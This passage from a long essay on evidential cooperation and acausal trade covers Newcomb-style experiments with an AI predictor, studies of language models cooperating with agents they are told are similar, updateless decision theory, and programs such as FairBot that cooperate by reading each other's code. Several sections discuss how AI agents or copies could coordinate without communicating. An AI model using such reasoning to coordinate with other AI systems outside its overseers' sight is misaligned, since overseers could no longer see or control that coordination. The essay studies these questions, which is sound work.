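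The participants' stated beliefs fit this explanation only loosely. With these payoffs, an evidentialist should leave the dollar only if she thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The average estimate in the second study was about 62%, which gives an expected payoff of $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both. People who took one box didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both. A statistical model that mixed causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices better than a purely causal one. But it gave only an 82.6% probability that evidential reasoning was more common with the AI than with the random device, which Naito and Shirado don't regard as decisive.

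Some participants had misunderstood the game. Several who took only box B said they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected, but if it had expected them to take both boxes, B was empty. Between 15% and 26% gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, which neither theory recommends. The AI's presence therefore accounts for between 15 and 30 percentage points of the share who took only box B in the first two studies, and some of those people may not have been reasoning evidentially.

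### Language models told how similar they are

Researchers can tell a language model how similar the other player is, as a number, and then read the model's reasoning. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. The researchers varied this percentage from 0% to 100% in steps of ten and collected ten answers at each step. If the percentage is read as *C*, cooperating gives the higher expected score when *C* is above 50%.

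When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model that chose more or less at random throughout. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at 80% similarity, but never at 100% similarity.

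The choices also followed the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 20% or 10%. Three of the five models they retested then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level somewhere between 10% and 30%. Kindness is a less likely explanation here than in Fischer's experiment, because the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points, seldom mentioned the players' combined welfare, and used superrationality as a justification more often as similarity rose.

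Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also tested whether a model favours copies of itself because they are copies. They concluded from more than 200,000 decisions by seven models that cooperation depends on whether the model expects the other agent's choices to correlate with its own. The models cooperated as much with strangers whose choices were correlated with theirs as with correlated copies.

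Many models can do the evidential calculation once they have a number, but they are much worse at judging whether the number means anything. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Wording also affected cooperation. When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage *difference*, Gemma cooperated only at 0% and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether.

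People may be no better. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

The models also overestimated their similarity when they had to work it out themselves. After reading one another's answers and explanations on a very difficult exam, they gave high similarity scores even though their answers often differed. The earlier paper *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by assuming that its trained agents observe how similar they are. Nobody gives the suffering reducer a similarity score, so she has to estimate it herself.

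The researchers chose most of the nine models partly for their low cost, and ran them at low reasoning effort where they could set it. Stronger models may well scrutinise such scores more carefully. They may also be more inclined to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, Claude's developer, which found that more capable models viewed EDT more favourably.

### What a record of choices leaves out

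None of these studies measures *C* directly, and a longer record of choices wouldn't necessarily help. GPT-5.4 mini illustrates Oesterheld's point that the data show no correlation between agents whose choices never vary. Two copies of it would make the same choice every time, but neither would ever cooperate, so nobody could calculate *C* from the record.

Random variation doesn't solve this. Claude Haiku cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity. If its runs are independent, two copies will make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and their recorded choices will again show no correlation.

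Hofstadter's results from a single group can't show whether the players' choices were correlated. Each cooperator faced five cooperators among the other nineteen players, while each defector faced six, which looks like a slightly negative correlation. But this difference of one in nineteen would appear in any group of twenty that included both cooperators and defectors, because a cooperator doesn't count herself among the others. To detect a real correlation, he would have needed many groups with different rates of cooperation.

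Choices can also match predictions simply because people respond to earlier predictions. In Naito and Shirado's fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and two boxes for the other half. Its predictions never changed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people who kept finding box B empty increasingly took both boxes. Judged by accuracy alone, the AI would appear to be learning to predict people's choices.

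Experiments also can't show whether evidential reasoning is correct. If two copies of a model cooperate and earn 2 points each, a causalist will still say that either could have earned 3 by defecting. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky, who calls both theories "eternally unfalsifiable" because they disagree only about the consequences of decisions that nobody made.

Drawing conclusions about distant minds is harder still, because the people in these experiments belong to one species and the language models learned from overlapping data. Oesterheld offers an evolutionary argument that could apply more widely. On a planet where near-copies of agents regularly appeared and played donation games, agents who cooperated with their near-copies would earn more and leave more descendants. Earth is a little like this, since children share their parents' genes and upbringing. Yet he leans towards thinking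 that people have no strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life. Evolution can also produce cooperation in other ways, such as through an instinct to help relatives, and these may be just as common elsewhere.

Oesterheld infers that people who take the argument for cooperation seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person. The low cooperation rates in Hofstadter's game are therefore evidence against a high *C* with an agent picked at random. They are much weaker evidence about agents who have studied the argument, as the suffering reducer has, because none of the experiments on people selected participants for having studied it.

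## What learning more about the others does to the correlation

The suffering reducer has to guess at *C* because she knows so little about the art lover. Learning more could improve her guess, but it can also remove her reason to cooperate, because under EDT a player's choice is evidence about the others only while she is unsure what they will do.

### The devious postal worker

Oesterheld shows this with a story about the twenty-player donation game, in which cooperating adds $2 to everyone else's payoff and defecting adds $5 to one's own. A player writes C, for cooperate, on a postcard and takes it to the post office. The staff there have handled these replies for years and learned to predict them almost perfectly, even for people who had never played before. They now tell each player what the others will do. This changed how people played, but the staff adjusted their methods and their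 forecasts are nearly flawless again. A postal worker reads the player's card and tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect and one will cooperate. He then hands back the card with a pen so that she can change her answer.

If she trusts the forecast far more than any hint her own choice could give, she should expect one other cooperator whatever she does. Cooperating then pays $2 and defecting pays $7. The forecast *screens off* her choice from the others' choices. A known fact *F* does this when

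P(the other cooperates | I cooperate, *F*) = P(the other cooperates | I defect, *F*)

Once she knows *F*, *C* is zero. The craving for gum did the same in the tickle defence.

Good news would have had the same effect. If the worker had told her that all nineteen would cooperate, she would get $38 by cooperating and $43 by defecting, so she should still defect.

The other players visited the same post office. Each heard a similar forecast and saw that defecting would pay more, so most of them defected. Hearing the forecast helps any one player but harms the group, which Oesterheld sums up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power." Without the forecast, all twenty might have cooperated and received $38 each.

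This is partly why he applies the argument to distant agents rather than to neighbours. People on Earth usually have plenty of other evidence about how those around them behave, so their own choices add little. But nobody can tell the suffering reducer what the distant art lover chose. The distance makes the art lover hard to model, but it also keeps out news that would weaken the correlation.

### One more draw from the same population

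Indirect news can also weaken a correlation. In the earlier model, a player counts her own decision as one more sample from a population, an unknown fraction of which cooperates. Suppose she starts with a *uniform prior*, which treats every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then watches *m* other agents choose. If *k* of them cooperate, her credence that the next agent cooperates should be (*k* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 2). *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* explains, in its model of how individuals respond to a group's choices, that this amounts to adding one imaginary observation of each kind to the real ones.

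If she then cooperates herself, her credence that the next agent cooperates becomes (*k* + 2) ÷ (*m* + 3). If she defects, it becomes (*k* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 3). The difference, which is the earlier 1 ÷ (*n* + 1) with the uniform prior counting as two observations, is

*C* = 1 ÷ (*m* + 3)

| Choices observed | *C* | Benefit needed for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | more than $3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | more than $4 |
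| 7 | 1/10 | more than $10 |
| 97 | 1/100 | more than $100 |

*C* does not depend on *k*, the number who cooperated. In the two-player game where giving up $5 brings the other player $20, *C* must exceed 1/4 for cooperation to be worthwhile. A player who has seen nobody choose should cooperate. After one observation she is indifferent, and after two she should defect, even if both of the people she watched cooperated.

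The suffering reducer, who needs a *C* above 1/100, becomes indifferent after 97 observations. Knowing how Hofstadter's twenty friends chose would leave her with a *C* of 1/23, which is still enough for her to cooperate, but the results of one experiment of ordinary size would remove her case for cooperating. This assumes that the people in the experiment come from the same population as the art lover. If they don't, their choices are weaker evidence about the art lover and reduce the correlation less.

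The calculation also assumes that the player's own choice is *exchangeable* with the others', meaning that her credences about who does what would stay the same if any two agents, including her, swapped places. *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* cites a Bayesian argument for using one's own choice as a sample of one. The argument is that if a single observation counted for nothing, so would a sample of any size. According to the paper, this reasoning is especially compelling in anonymous one-shot games, where players have little else to go on.

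The argument is sound for a chip drawn from an urn, but the player knows a good deal about why she chooses as she does, and someone who cooperates because of the correlation may be nothing like a random draw. Suppose that, with Buhler's doubts in mind, the suffering reducer gives exchangeability a credence of 10%, thinks her choice is no evidence about the others' choices if exchangeability fails, and keeps that credence fixed whatever she sees or does. Her *C* then starts at 1/30 and falls to 1/100 after only seven observations.

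Other kinds of knowledge can raise *C*. If a player learns that someone she took for a stranger is a near-copy of her, *C* rises to almost 1. If she then learns that the near-copy has already cooperated, *C* falls to zero. The demand for a "reliable model" of the others is therefore ambiguous, because a model of how they decide may strengthen the case for cooperating, while a model that predicts what they decide without reference to her will weaken it.

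### Deciding before the news arrives

The player in the post office could have protected herself by committing, before she left home, to cooperate whatever she heard there. If the other players are similar enough to her, her commitment is evidence that they made one too. A pessimistic forecast can't be self-fulfilling if the players ignore it, so she would then have reason to expect better news.

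A thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging* applies the same idea to a coin. Omega, a perfectly reliable and trustworthy predictor, tells an agent that it will toss a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega will ask her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega will predict whether she would have paid on tails, and give her $10,000 if the answer is yes. An agent who can commit to paying before the toss should expect to gain

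0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the $100. If she made no commitment, she now gains nothing by paying. Learning how the coin landed spoils a good arrangement in the same way that learning about the other players does.

*Updateless choice* means doing what one would have wanted to commit to before learning such facts, whether or not one actually made the commitment. An updateless agent pays Omega and cooperates in the post office. She still responds to information. In Oesterheld's example, an apple tastes foul. Anyone planning in advance would plan to throw away a foul apple and eat a good one, so an updateless agent throws it away, as everyone else does. The two ways of choosing lead to different actions only in unusual cases.

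An evidentialist who is unable to commit may pay to stay ignorant. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor foresees both of her choices. She knows that if she sees inside, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, so the opaque box is probably empty. If she doesn't see inside, she will take only the opaque box and will very probably find $1,000,000 in it. Under EDT, she should pay the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling than John's paying for better news in his cell, because the dollar protects her from a bad choice that she can already foresee making.

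Christiano suspects that the two players at his wormhole already have evidence like the postal worker's forecast. Each has seen other people play prisoner's dilemmas, which probably screens off much of the correlation between the two players' choices. He therefore expects the effective correlation to be larger, perhaps much larger, for players who follow an updateless version of EDT. Such a player judges her policy by the credences she had before making those observations, so the observations can't screen off any of the correlation.

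The difference could be large. In the sampling illustration, a player who has watched 97 choices has a *C* of 1/100, but she uses a *C* of 1/3 if she asks what she would have committed to before watching any. The suffering reducer would then go from being indifferent to expecting about 33 units in return for the 1 she gives up.

### Paying when one knows one will lose

An updateless player sometimes gives up money when she knows that she will get nothing for it. She pays even after seeing that the coin has landed tails. In the post office, she cooperates at a cost of $5 even though she is nearly certain that eighteen others will defect. Many people find it hard to call this rational, however good the policy looked beforehand.

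In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends their reaction. Following the philosopher Brian Hedden, he treats a person at two times as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. The earlier one may want the later one to pay Omega, but the later one knows how the coin fell and has no more duty to carry out the earlier one's plan than a stranger's.

If the earlier self can really bind her later self, she should, and ordinary reasoning is enough to show why. But DiGiovanni denies that merely intending to pay binds her. He grants that people often follow through on their intentions. Usually this is because they have learned nothing relevant in between, or because something else motivates them, such as guilt at the thought of betraying a friend's secret. Neither gives someone much reason to pay after seeing a coin land tails. He worries that people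 overestimate how much they can infer about distant agents from their own intentions, because they could always have decided otherwise when the time came. The suffering reducer had this problem with the commitment she made on Monday and had to honour on Friday.

He accepts that it might be beneficial to convince oneself in advance that updateless choice is rational. But some uses of the idea rely on an earlier self who never existed, such as one who had not yet learned whether she would exist.

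It's also unclear how far back an updateless agent should go. Isaacs and Levinstein mention one proposal, Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which roughly tells people to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the beginning of their lives. Newborns have no credences about evidential cooperation, so the suffering reducer would have to make some up. That weakens Christiano's point as a reply to the main objection, because updateless choice makes the correlation larger by relying on the prior, which is the part of the estimate with the least support. In the illustration, the *C* of 1/3 comes entirely from the uniform prior, before any evidence.

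Christiano has an argument for updateless choice that doesn't depend on commitments. Suppose an agent cares about the total winnings of all her copies, and *N* of them in a very large universe are offered the same bet on a mathematical claim. She starts 50% confident that the claim is true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time then outputs "true". The bet pays $1 if the claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false, so it is terrible for someone who is only 99% sure.

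Under EDT, though, she has to add up the winnings of every copy who saw the same display, since they will all choose as she does. If the claim is true, 99% of the copies saw it, and if it is false, only 1% did. An agent who has already raised her credence to 99% therefore calculates

0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01*N* × $1,000 ≈ $0.88*N*

and takes the bet. She has used the calculator's evidence twice, first in her credence and then in the number of copies. If she leaves her credence at 50% and only counts copies, the bet is worth about −$4.50*N*, and she refuses.

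This is a good reason for an agent who cares about all her copies not to update before she counts them. It is a weaker reason for someone who cares only about her own winnings. It also doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because the world in which the coin landed heads may not exist anywhere.

### What a causalist would commit to

Causalists can see the value of commitments too. In another of Oesterheld's stories, Omega tells a player one morning that it will copy her atom by atom that night. The next day, she and her nineteen copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega leaves her a short book on using self-hypnosis to commit to any action.

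Suppose she is a causalist who doesn't care about her copies. She knows that once they exist, none of them will be able to affect the others, so all twenty will defect and get $5,000 each. But today there is still only one of her, and any change she makes to her dispositions will pass to every copy. By hypnotising herself into cooperating, she causes all twenty to cooperate and gets $38,000. An evidentialist wouldn't need to hypnotise herself, because her copies would cooperate anyway.

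A causalist might face many games like this, so she could make one general commitment rather than one for each: from now on, she will do whatever she would have committed herself today to do. This covers any copy or prediction made from her later self, but not those that already exist. In the counterfactual mugging, she would commit to paying only if Omega were going to base its prediction on a future version of her. Oesterheld would commit even if Omega had studied a past version of him or had already tossed the coin, as long as he didn't yet know the result.

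The suffering reducer's commitment does nothing for cooperation with strangers elsewhere. The art lover didn't develop from the suffering reducer's future self, so the suffering reducer can't cause the art lover to cooperate by changing her own dispositions today.

Oesterheld allows one exception. On the Everett interpretation of quantum physics, the universe constantly splits into branches that can't affect one another, and each split produces near-copies of everyone in it. A causalist who makes the commitment can cause a very large number of her later versions to cooperate with each other, because they all descend from her. This gives her a weaker form of the argument for distant cooperation, which covers her successors in other branches but not agents who evolved separately.

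### Which evidence an evidentialist would buy

Oesterheld expects evidentialists who think about commitments to become updateless about everything they learn in future. Finnveden argues that this is not quite what they would choose. He assumes that an agent's choice may be evidence about what another agent chooses, but not about anything the other might observe before choosing. This rules out agents who predict others' choices or see them before making their own.

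Suppose Alice and Bob will each send a program to play for them in a game where paying $1 gives the other side $10. Each can send a program that always defects, or an updateless one that cooperates if it expects its twin to do the same. Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to send the updateless program, and that her own decision about which to send is no evidence about his. Her updateless program would cooperate, since its expected gain from doing so is 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4. But Alice does better by sending the defector, which saves her the dollar whatever Bob's program does. Two updateless programs would make correlated choices, but that correlation begins only after Alice has decided which program to send, so it gives her no reason to send the updateless one.

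Finnveden infers that an agent following EDT would want its successor to help those who were correlated with the agent when it made the commitment, not those who are correlated with the successor. The agent would also want its successor to keep gathering evidence about who the first group were.

Evidence about the correlation can be worth paying for because it can make cooperation possible. Suppose two players can each pay $1 to give the other $3, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the correlation, *C*, exceeds 1/3. They think *C* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1, an average of 0.3, so both should defect. But suppose each can press a button that reveals the true figure. If they both press it and pay only when the figure is 0.5, each expects to gain 0.5 × (0.5 × $3 − $1), or 25 cents, minus the cost of pressing.

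The button differs from the postal worker's forecast in what it does to *C* on average. If a player's choice is no evidence about what the button will show, then

*C* = P(high) × *C*(if high) + P(low) × *C*(if low)

In the example, 0.3 is the average of 0.5 and 0.1. Pressing the button may raise or lower *C*, but she can't predict which. A forecast of the others' choices is an exception. Her own choice is evidence about what the forecast will be, so she can tell before she hears it that *C* will fall. The observations in the sampling illustration are also exceptions, because *C* falls from 1/3 to 1/4 after the first one, whatever it turns out to be.

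An agent must also leave out her own decision when working out whose choices correlated with hers. Suppose Alice has decided to pay and asks how strongly Carol's choice correlated with that decision. Given that Alice pays, the probability that Alice pays is 1 whatever Carol does, so Carol's *C* is zero. If everyone reasoned this way, nobody would help anyone. Finnveden guesses that, under his assumption, an agent can safely use any evidence that isn't an effect of her own choice.

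His strangest result concerns players whose correlations run in one direction. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's, and Carol's about Alice's, each with a *C* of 0.5, and *C* is zero in the other direction. Each player can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice pays Bob, that suggests Bob will pay Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice. If she pays Carol, that suggests Bob will pay Alice. So each player should pay the one whose choice is evidence about their own.

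Now suppose that each *C* of 0.5 stands for an even chance of a perfect link or none, and that for 10 cents a player can find out whether any one of the links is real. Alice has three policies to consider:

| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without checking | $0.50 |
| Check her own link to Bob, and pay Carol only if it is real | $0.15 |
| Check Carol's link to her, and pay Carol only if it is real | $0.90 |

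The second policy does badly because Bob, if he follows it too, will often find that he has no link to Carol and keep his money. Under the third, Bob checks whether Alice's link to him is real. In the only cases where her choice is evidence about his, he finds that the link is real and pays. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it, since it means that Alice need not investigate her own influence at all. He is somewhat reassured by the symmetrical case, where both players want the same facts and the advice matches common sense.

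These results apply to an agent who can choose her successor's policy, and an agent who can't has more reason to avoid information. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an even chance of gaining power, and both would benefit from agreeing that whoever gains it will help the other. Once Alice learns that she has gained power, she no longer has a reason to take part. New evidence might also end her later self's correlation with agents she now wants to benefit. Finnveden thinks she will seek evidence about correlations mainly when it bears on both her present and later correlations.

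Finnveden's buttons could stand for two kinds of inquiry. One is ordinary investigation into which of several decision procedures another agent uses. The other is philosophical reflection on how strongly two known procedures correlate, a question that ordinary probability theory handles badly. The suffering reducer could do both by studying how evolved minds are likely to reason and whether such reasoning should count as similar to hers. But if she can't commit herself in advance, she has a reason not to collect data on how often people cooperate after studying the argument, because any result would lower her *C*.

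## Cooperating through prediction instead of similarity

The postal worker's forecast removed the player's reason to cooperate because she learned from it what the others would do. She may still have a reason if the others can forecast her. Suppose the art lover is good at predicting the suffering reducer and helps only agents she predicts will help others. The suffering reducer's choice is then evidence about what the art lover predicted, and so about whether the art lover relieves any suffering. This works even if the two don't think alike.

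Such an exchange is usually called acausal trade. An online article titled *acausal trade* describes it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. Christiano compares it to selling a toaster for $1. The seller gives toasters to people who pay because she expects to get the dollar if she has that policy and not otherwise. Distant traders can have a similar policy, but they have to act on predictions because neither will ever see the other do its part.

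### How much a prediction is worth

Christiano calls this reason to cooperate reciprocity. In his wormhole game, *R* is the part of the gap between P(the other cooperates | I cooperate) and P(the other cooperates | I defect) that comes through the other player's prediction. He then uses *C* only for the part that comes directly from similarity. Both parts count in the same way, so together with kindness, *K*, the condition for cooperating becomes

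*K* + *C* + *R* > 0.5

Suppose that with probability *t* the other player cooperates exactly when she predicts cooperation, that otherwise she ignores her prediction, and that her prediction is right with probability *a* whichever choice the first player makes. Then *R* is *t* × (2*a* − 1). If *t* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.7, *R* is 0.2. With *K* at 0.2 and *C* at 0.05, the sum is 0.45, so the first player should defect. If *a* were 0.8, the sum would be 0.55 and the first player should cooperate.

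The phrase "whichever choice the first player makes" is important. One reader objected to Christiano that people predict their friends' behaviour quite well. Christiano answered that such predictions depend heavily on things other than the decision still to be made, such as past behaviour. For example, someone who has watched a generous friend for years and always predicts that she will cooperate may be right 95% of the time. But he also predicts cooperation when she defects, so *R* is zero.

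Christiano therefore doubts that *R* alone will often justify cooperating. The other player doesn't need to run a literal simulation, but she must predict far better than people can today. He is less sure about updateless players, for whom he thinks *R* might exceed 0.5. A causalist has a reason to cooperate only if the other player's reasoning simulates the causalist in such detail that the causalist might be inside the simulation.

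### Programs that read each other's code

If both traders act on predictions of each other, they face a loop, which Oesterheld considers the main technical difficulty. The suffering reducer has to predict what the art lover will do, but that depends on what the art lover predicts the suffering reducer will do, and so on.

The clearest case of agents escaping the loop is two computer programs that read each other's source code and then play the prisoner's dilemma once. In the 1980s, Howard and McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. With the payoffs from the exchange of caps, two people who both submit this program get 3 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1, so neither can do better by switching. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a *program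 equilibrium*.

This kind of cooperation is brittle, because a trivial difference between the two programs' code makes both defect. Running the opponent's code to see what it does would be more flexible, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that instead searches for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic (Peano arithmetic), that its opponent cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

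When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which one occurs. For any statement φ, Peano arithmetic can prove φ whenever it can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true".

Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The argument has five steps:

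1. FairBot 1 cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true. Likewise, if A is provable, B is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would yield a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can prove step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

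Löb's theorem has a short proof. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". If L is provable, Peano arithmetic can prove both L and that L is provable, so it can prove φ. By assumption, φ is true if it is provable, so if L is provable, then φ. This is L itself, so Peano arithmetic has proved L, and φ follows.

No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too, so exploiting it would require Peano arithmetic to prove something false. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues correct this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its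 opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with the program that always cooperates.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a proof-checking language to verify such arguments for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent defects end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting. When one of these programs meets FairBot, the program cooperates and FairBot defects.

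Even a causalist could submit FairBot to such a contest, because submitting a defecting program instead would cause her opponent's program, which reads her code, to defect.

### Seeing only one number

Agents rarely have full access to each other's reasoning. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether agents can cooperate with much less information. In their setting, two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two are.

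In the main example, each policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Suppose one person lowers her threshold to 0.9. This raises the number both policies receive by 0.1. The other policy now defects 10% of the time, and hers defects 20% of the time because its threshold is also lower. With the payoffs from the exchange of caps, she gains 0.2 from her policy's defections and loses 0.3 from the other policy's, so she should leave her threshold at 1.

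This works in the example only if the payoff from mutual cooperation is at least twice the payoff from mutual defection. Even then, mutual cooperation is one of many equilibria, and policies that always defect are also in equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself, including outcomes in which one player cooperates more than the other. In symmetric games with additive payoffs, these unequal outcomes are never the best available equilibrium if the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies and gives little information about very different policies.

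Neural networks had trouble finding the cooperative equilibria without initial training. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. The networks took turns learning their best response to each other, and all 26 runs ended in roughly mutual defection. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, and 26 of these runs reached partial cooperation. The average payoff was −2.77, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but partly unlearned this cooperation when they trained against each other.

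Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs had about each other. Each program received a signal that removed some fraction of its uncertainty about which of eight programs it faced. It cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if it had no uncertainty. When programs required 80% confidence and the signal reflected how opponents behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% for programs that required only 50% confidence and 100% for programs that required certainty.

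### A partner who observes nothing

The art lover has neither the suffering reducer's code nor a measure of their similarity. Duclaux and colleagues prove a result about such cases. A player has "undetectable deviations" if she can always change what her program does without changing what her opponent observes. If both players have them, they can achieve only what they could have achieved without programs, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Cooperation fails because either player could replace her cooperating program with one that defects but looks the same, and the other program would go on cooperating.

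This result assumes that when one player switches programs, the other's program stays the same. An evidentialist needn't accept that, because her switching may be evidence that the other player has switched too. Under Kundu and colleagues' own definition of equilibrium, a player who changes her strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability *b*, and otherwise to keep the same strategy. In the game they gave the language models, a player who abandons mutual cooperation expects 3 − 2*b* points instead of 2, so she should stay if *b* is above one half. This reasoning can apply to distant agents because nobody has to observe anything. But *b* has the same role as *C*, and the suffering reducer still has to estimate it.

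Agents might learn how similar they are without anyone telling them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict both their own actions and everything they will observe. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about others without reading their code or receiving a similarity score. Its predictions converge on the truth if its initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give some weight to the correct description of the world, including the agent itself. Agents that meet this condition can predict one another consistently, which is another way out of the loop.

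Meulemans and colleagues also prove that if such an agent starts by favouring simple worlds, its own policy always carries some information about its environment. Worlds containing similar agents have shorter descriptions, so the agent gives them more weight at the start. This is some reason to think distant choices aren't completely independent, but the information could be very slight, and it needn't mean that one agent's cooperation makes another's more likely. Convergence wouldn't help the suffering reducer either, because it depends on observations and she will never observe the art lover.

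She might still predict the art lover from theory. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* describes a possible science of how civilisations develop, which it calls "psychohistory" after the one in Isaac Asimov's novels. It would aim to predict broad clusters of civilisations with similar values rather than individual civilisations. One cluster might care only about happiness and another only about truth, and each could do a lot for the other's goal while giving up little of its own. The data would at first come from a single history, though people could test theories with simulations or against any aliens they met. Both sides would also need to arrive at similar maps of the clusters. The essay assumes that humanity controls many galaxies by then, so the suffering reducer can't make such predictions now.

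### A forecaster who knows only the type

Someone who can predict only how clusters of agents behave can't tell whether one particular agent will cooperate, but Christiano argues that this needn't eliminate reciprocity. In the wormhole game, let *S* be the set of players the other player can't distinguish from the decider, and suppose the other player's beliefs about *S* are accurate on average. If the decider cooperates, this is evidence that more of *S* cooperates, and therefore that the other player expects more cooperation from everyone in *S* and will cooperate more readily with all of them.

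Suppose that *S* has 10,000 members who each play their own game, that the decider's *C* with each of the others is 0.01, and that she values each of their lives at a tenth of her own. If she cooperates, she should expect about 100 more members to cooperate. Each cooperator takes an extra 1% risk of dying, so the expected loss, weighted by how much she values each life, is about 0.11 lives. Opponents also become about one percentage point more confident that members of *S* will cooperate. If each opponent's chance of cooperating rises by the same amount, each of the 10,000 members becomes about 0.02 percentage points less likely to die, which is worth about 0.20 lives to her. She should therefore cooperate, but if opponents respond only half as strongly, the benefit falls to 0.10 lives and she should defect.

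This argument gives selfish players little reason to cooperate. If the decider cares only about her own life, cooperating means accepting a 1% risk to reduce her danger by 0.02 percentage points. The argument is also weaker if the people whose choices correlate with hers are the ones she cares about most, because they bear most of the cost while everyone in *S* shares the benefit. The other player's knowledge can reduce this problem. For example, overthinking might explain both whose choices correlate with the decider's and whose values she shares. If the other player knows that the decider overthinks, then everyone in *S* overthinks, so the trait no longer links correlated choices to shared values within *S*.

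Christiano has the least trust in the assumption that the other player has accurate beliefs about *S* as a whole, even though she doesn't know which member of it she faces. She may be bad at reasoning about people who overthink. If so, *S* would have to include imaginary versions of such people, some of them logically impossible. He thinks an updateless agent could more plausibly accept this, but warns that the whole account may be wrong.

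This is a serious weakness for the suffering reducer. The art lover has never observed anyone in the suffering reducer's part of the universe, so any accurate beliefs she has about people there must come from theory. The art lover can therefore reciprocate only if she has a reliable model of people like the suffering reducer, who can't give her one or check whether she has one.

### Whether similarity needs a model too

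According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, the companion piece to Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil's essay, ECL avoids this requirement. It relies on direct correlation between the agents' choices, whereas the traders in discussions of acausal trade often try to simulate each other. Oesterheld similarly describes superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which the agents' knowledge already implies the correlation, "avoiding the need for explicit mutual modeling". He therefore thinks superrationality is much easier to apply and recommends it to humans, while people usually discuss acausal trade only for superintelligent AIs.

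A commenter on the companion piece doubts that ECL and acausal trade are so different. Suppose the suffering reducer has always made the same decisions as another agent, but then starts reasoning about ECL while the other doesn't. If she cooperates because their choices correlate, she is acting on a reason the other agent lacks, which may break the correlation. She therefore has to work out whether the correlation survives her taking it into account, and the commenter suspects that this would look much like the mutual prediction in acausal trade.

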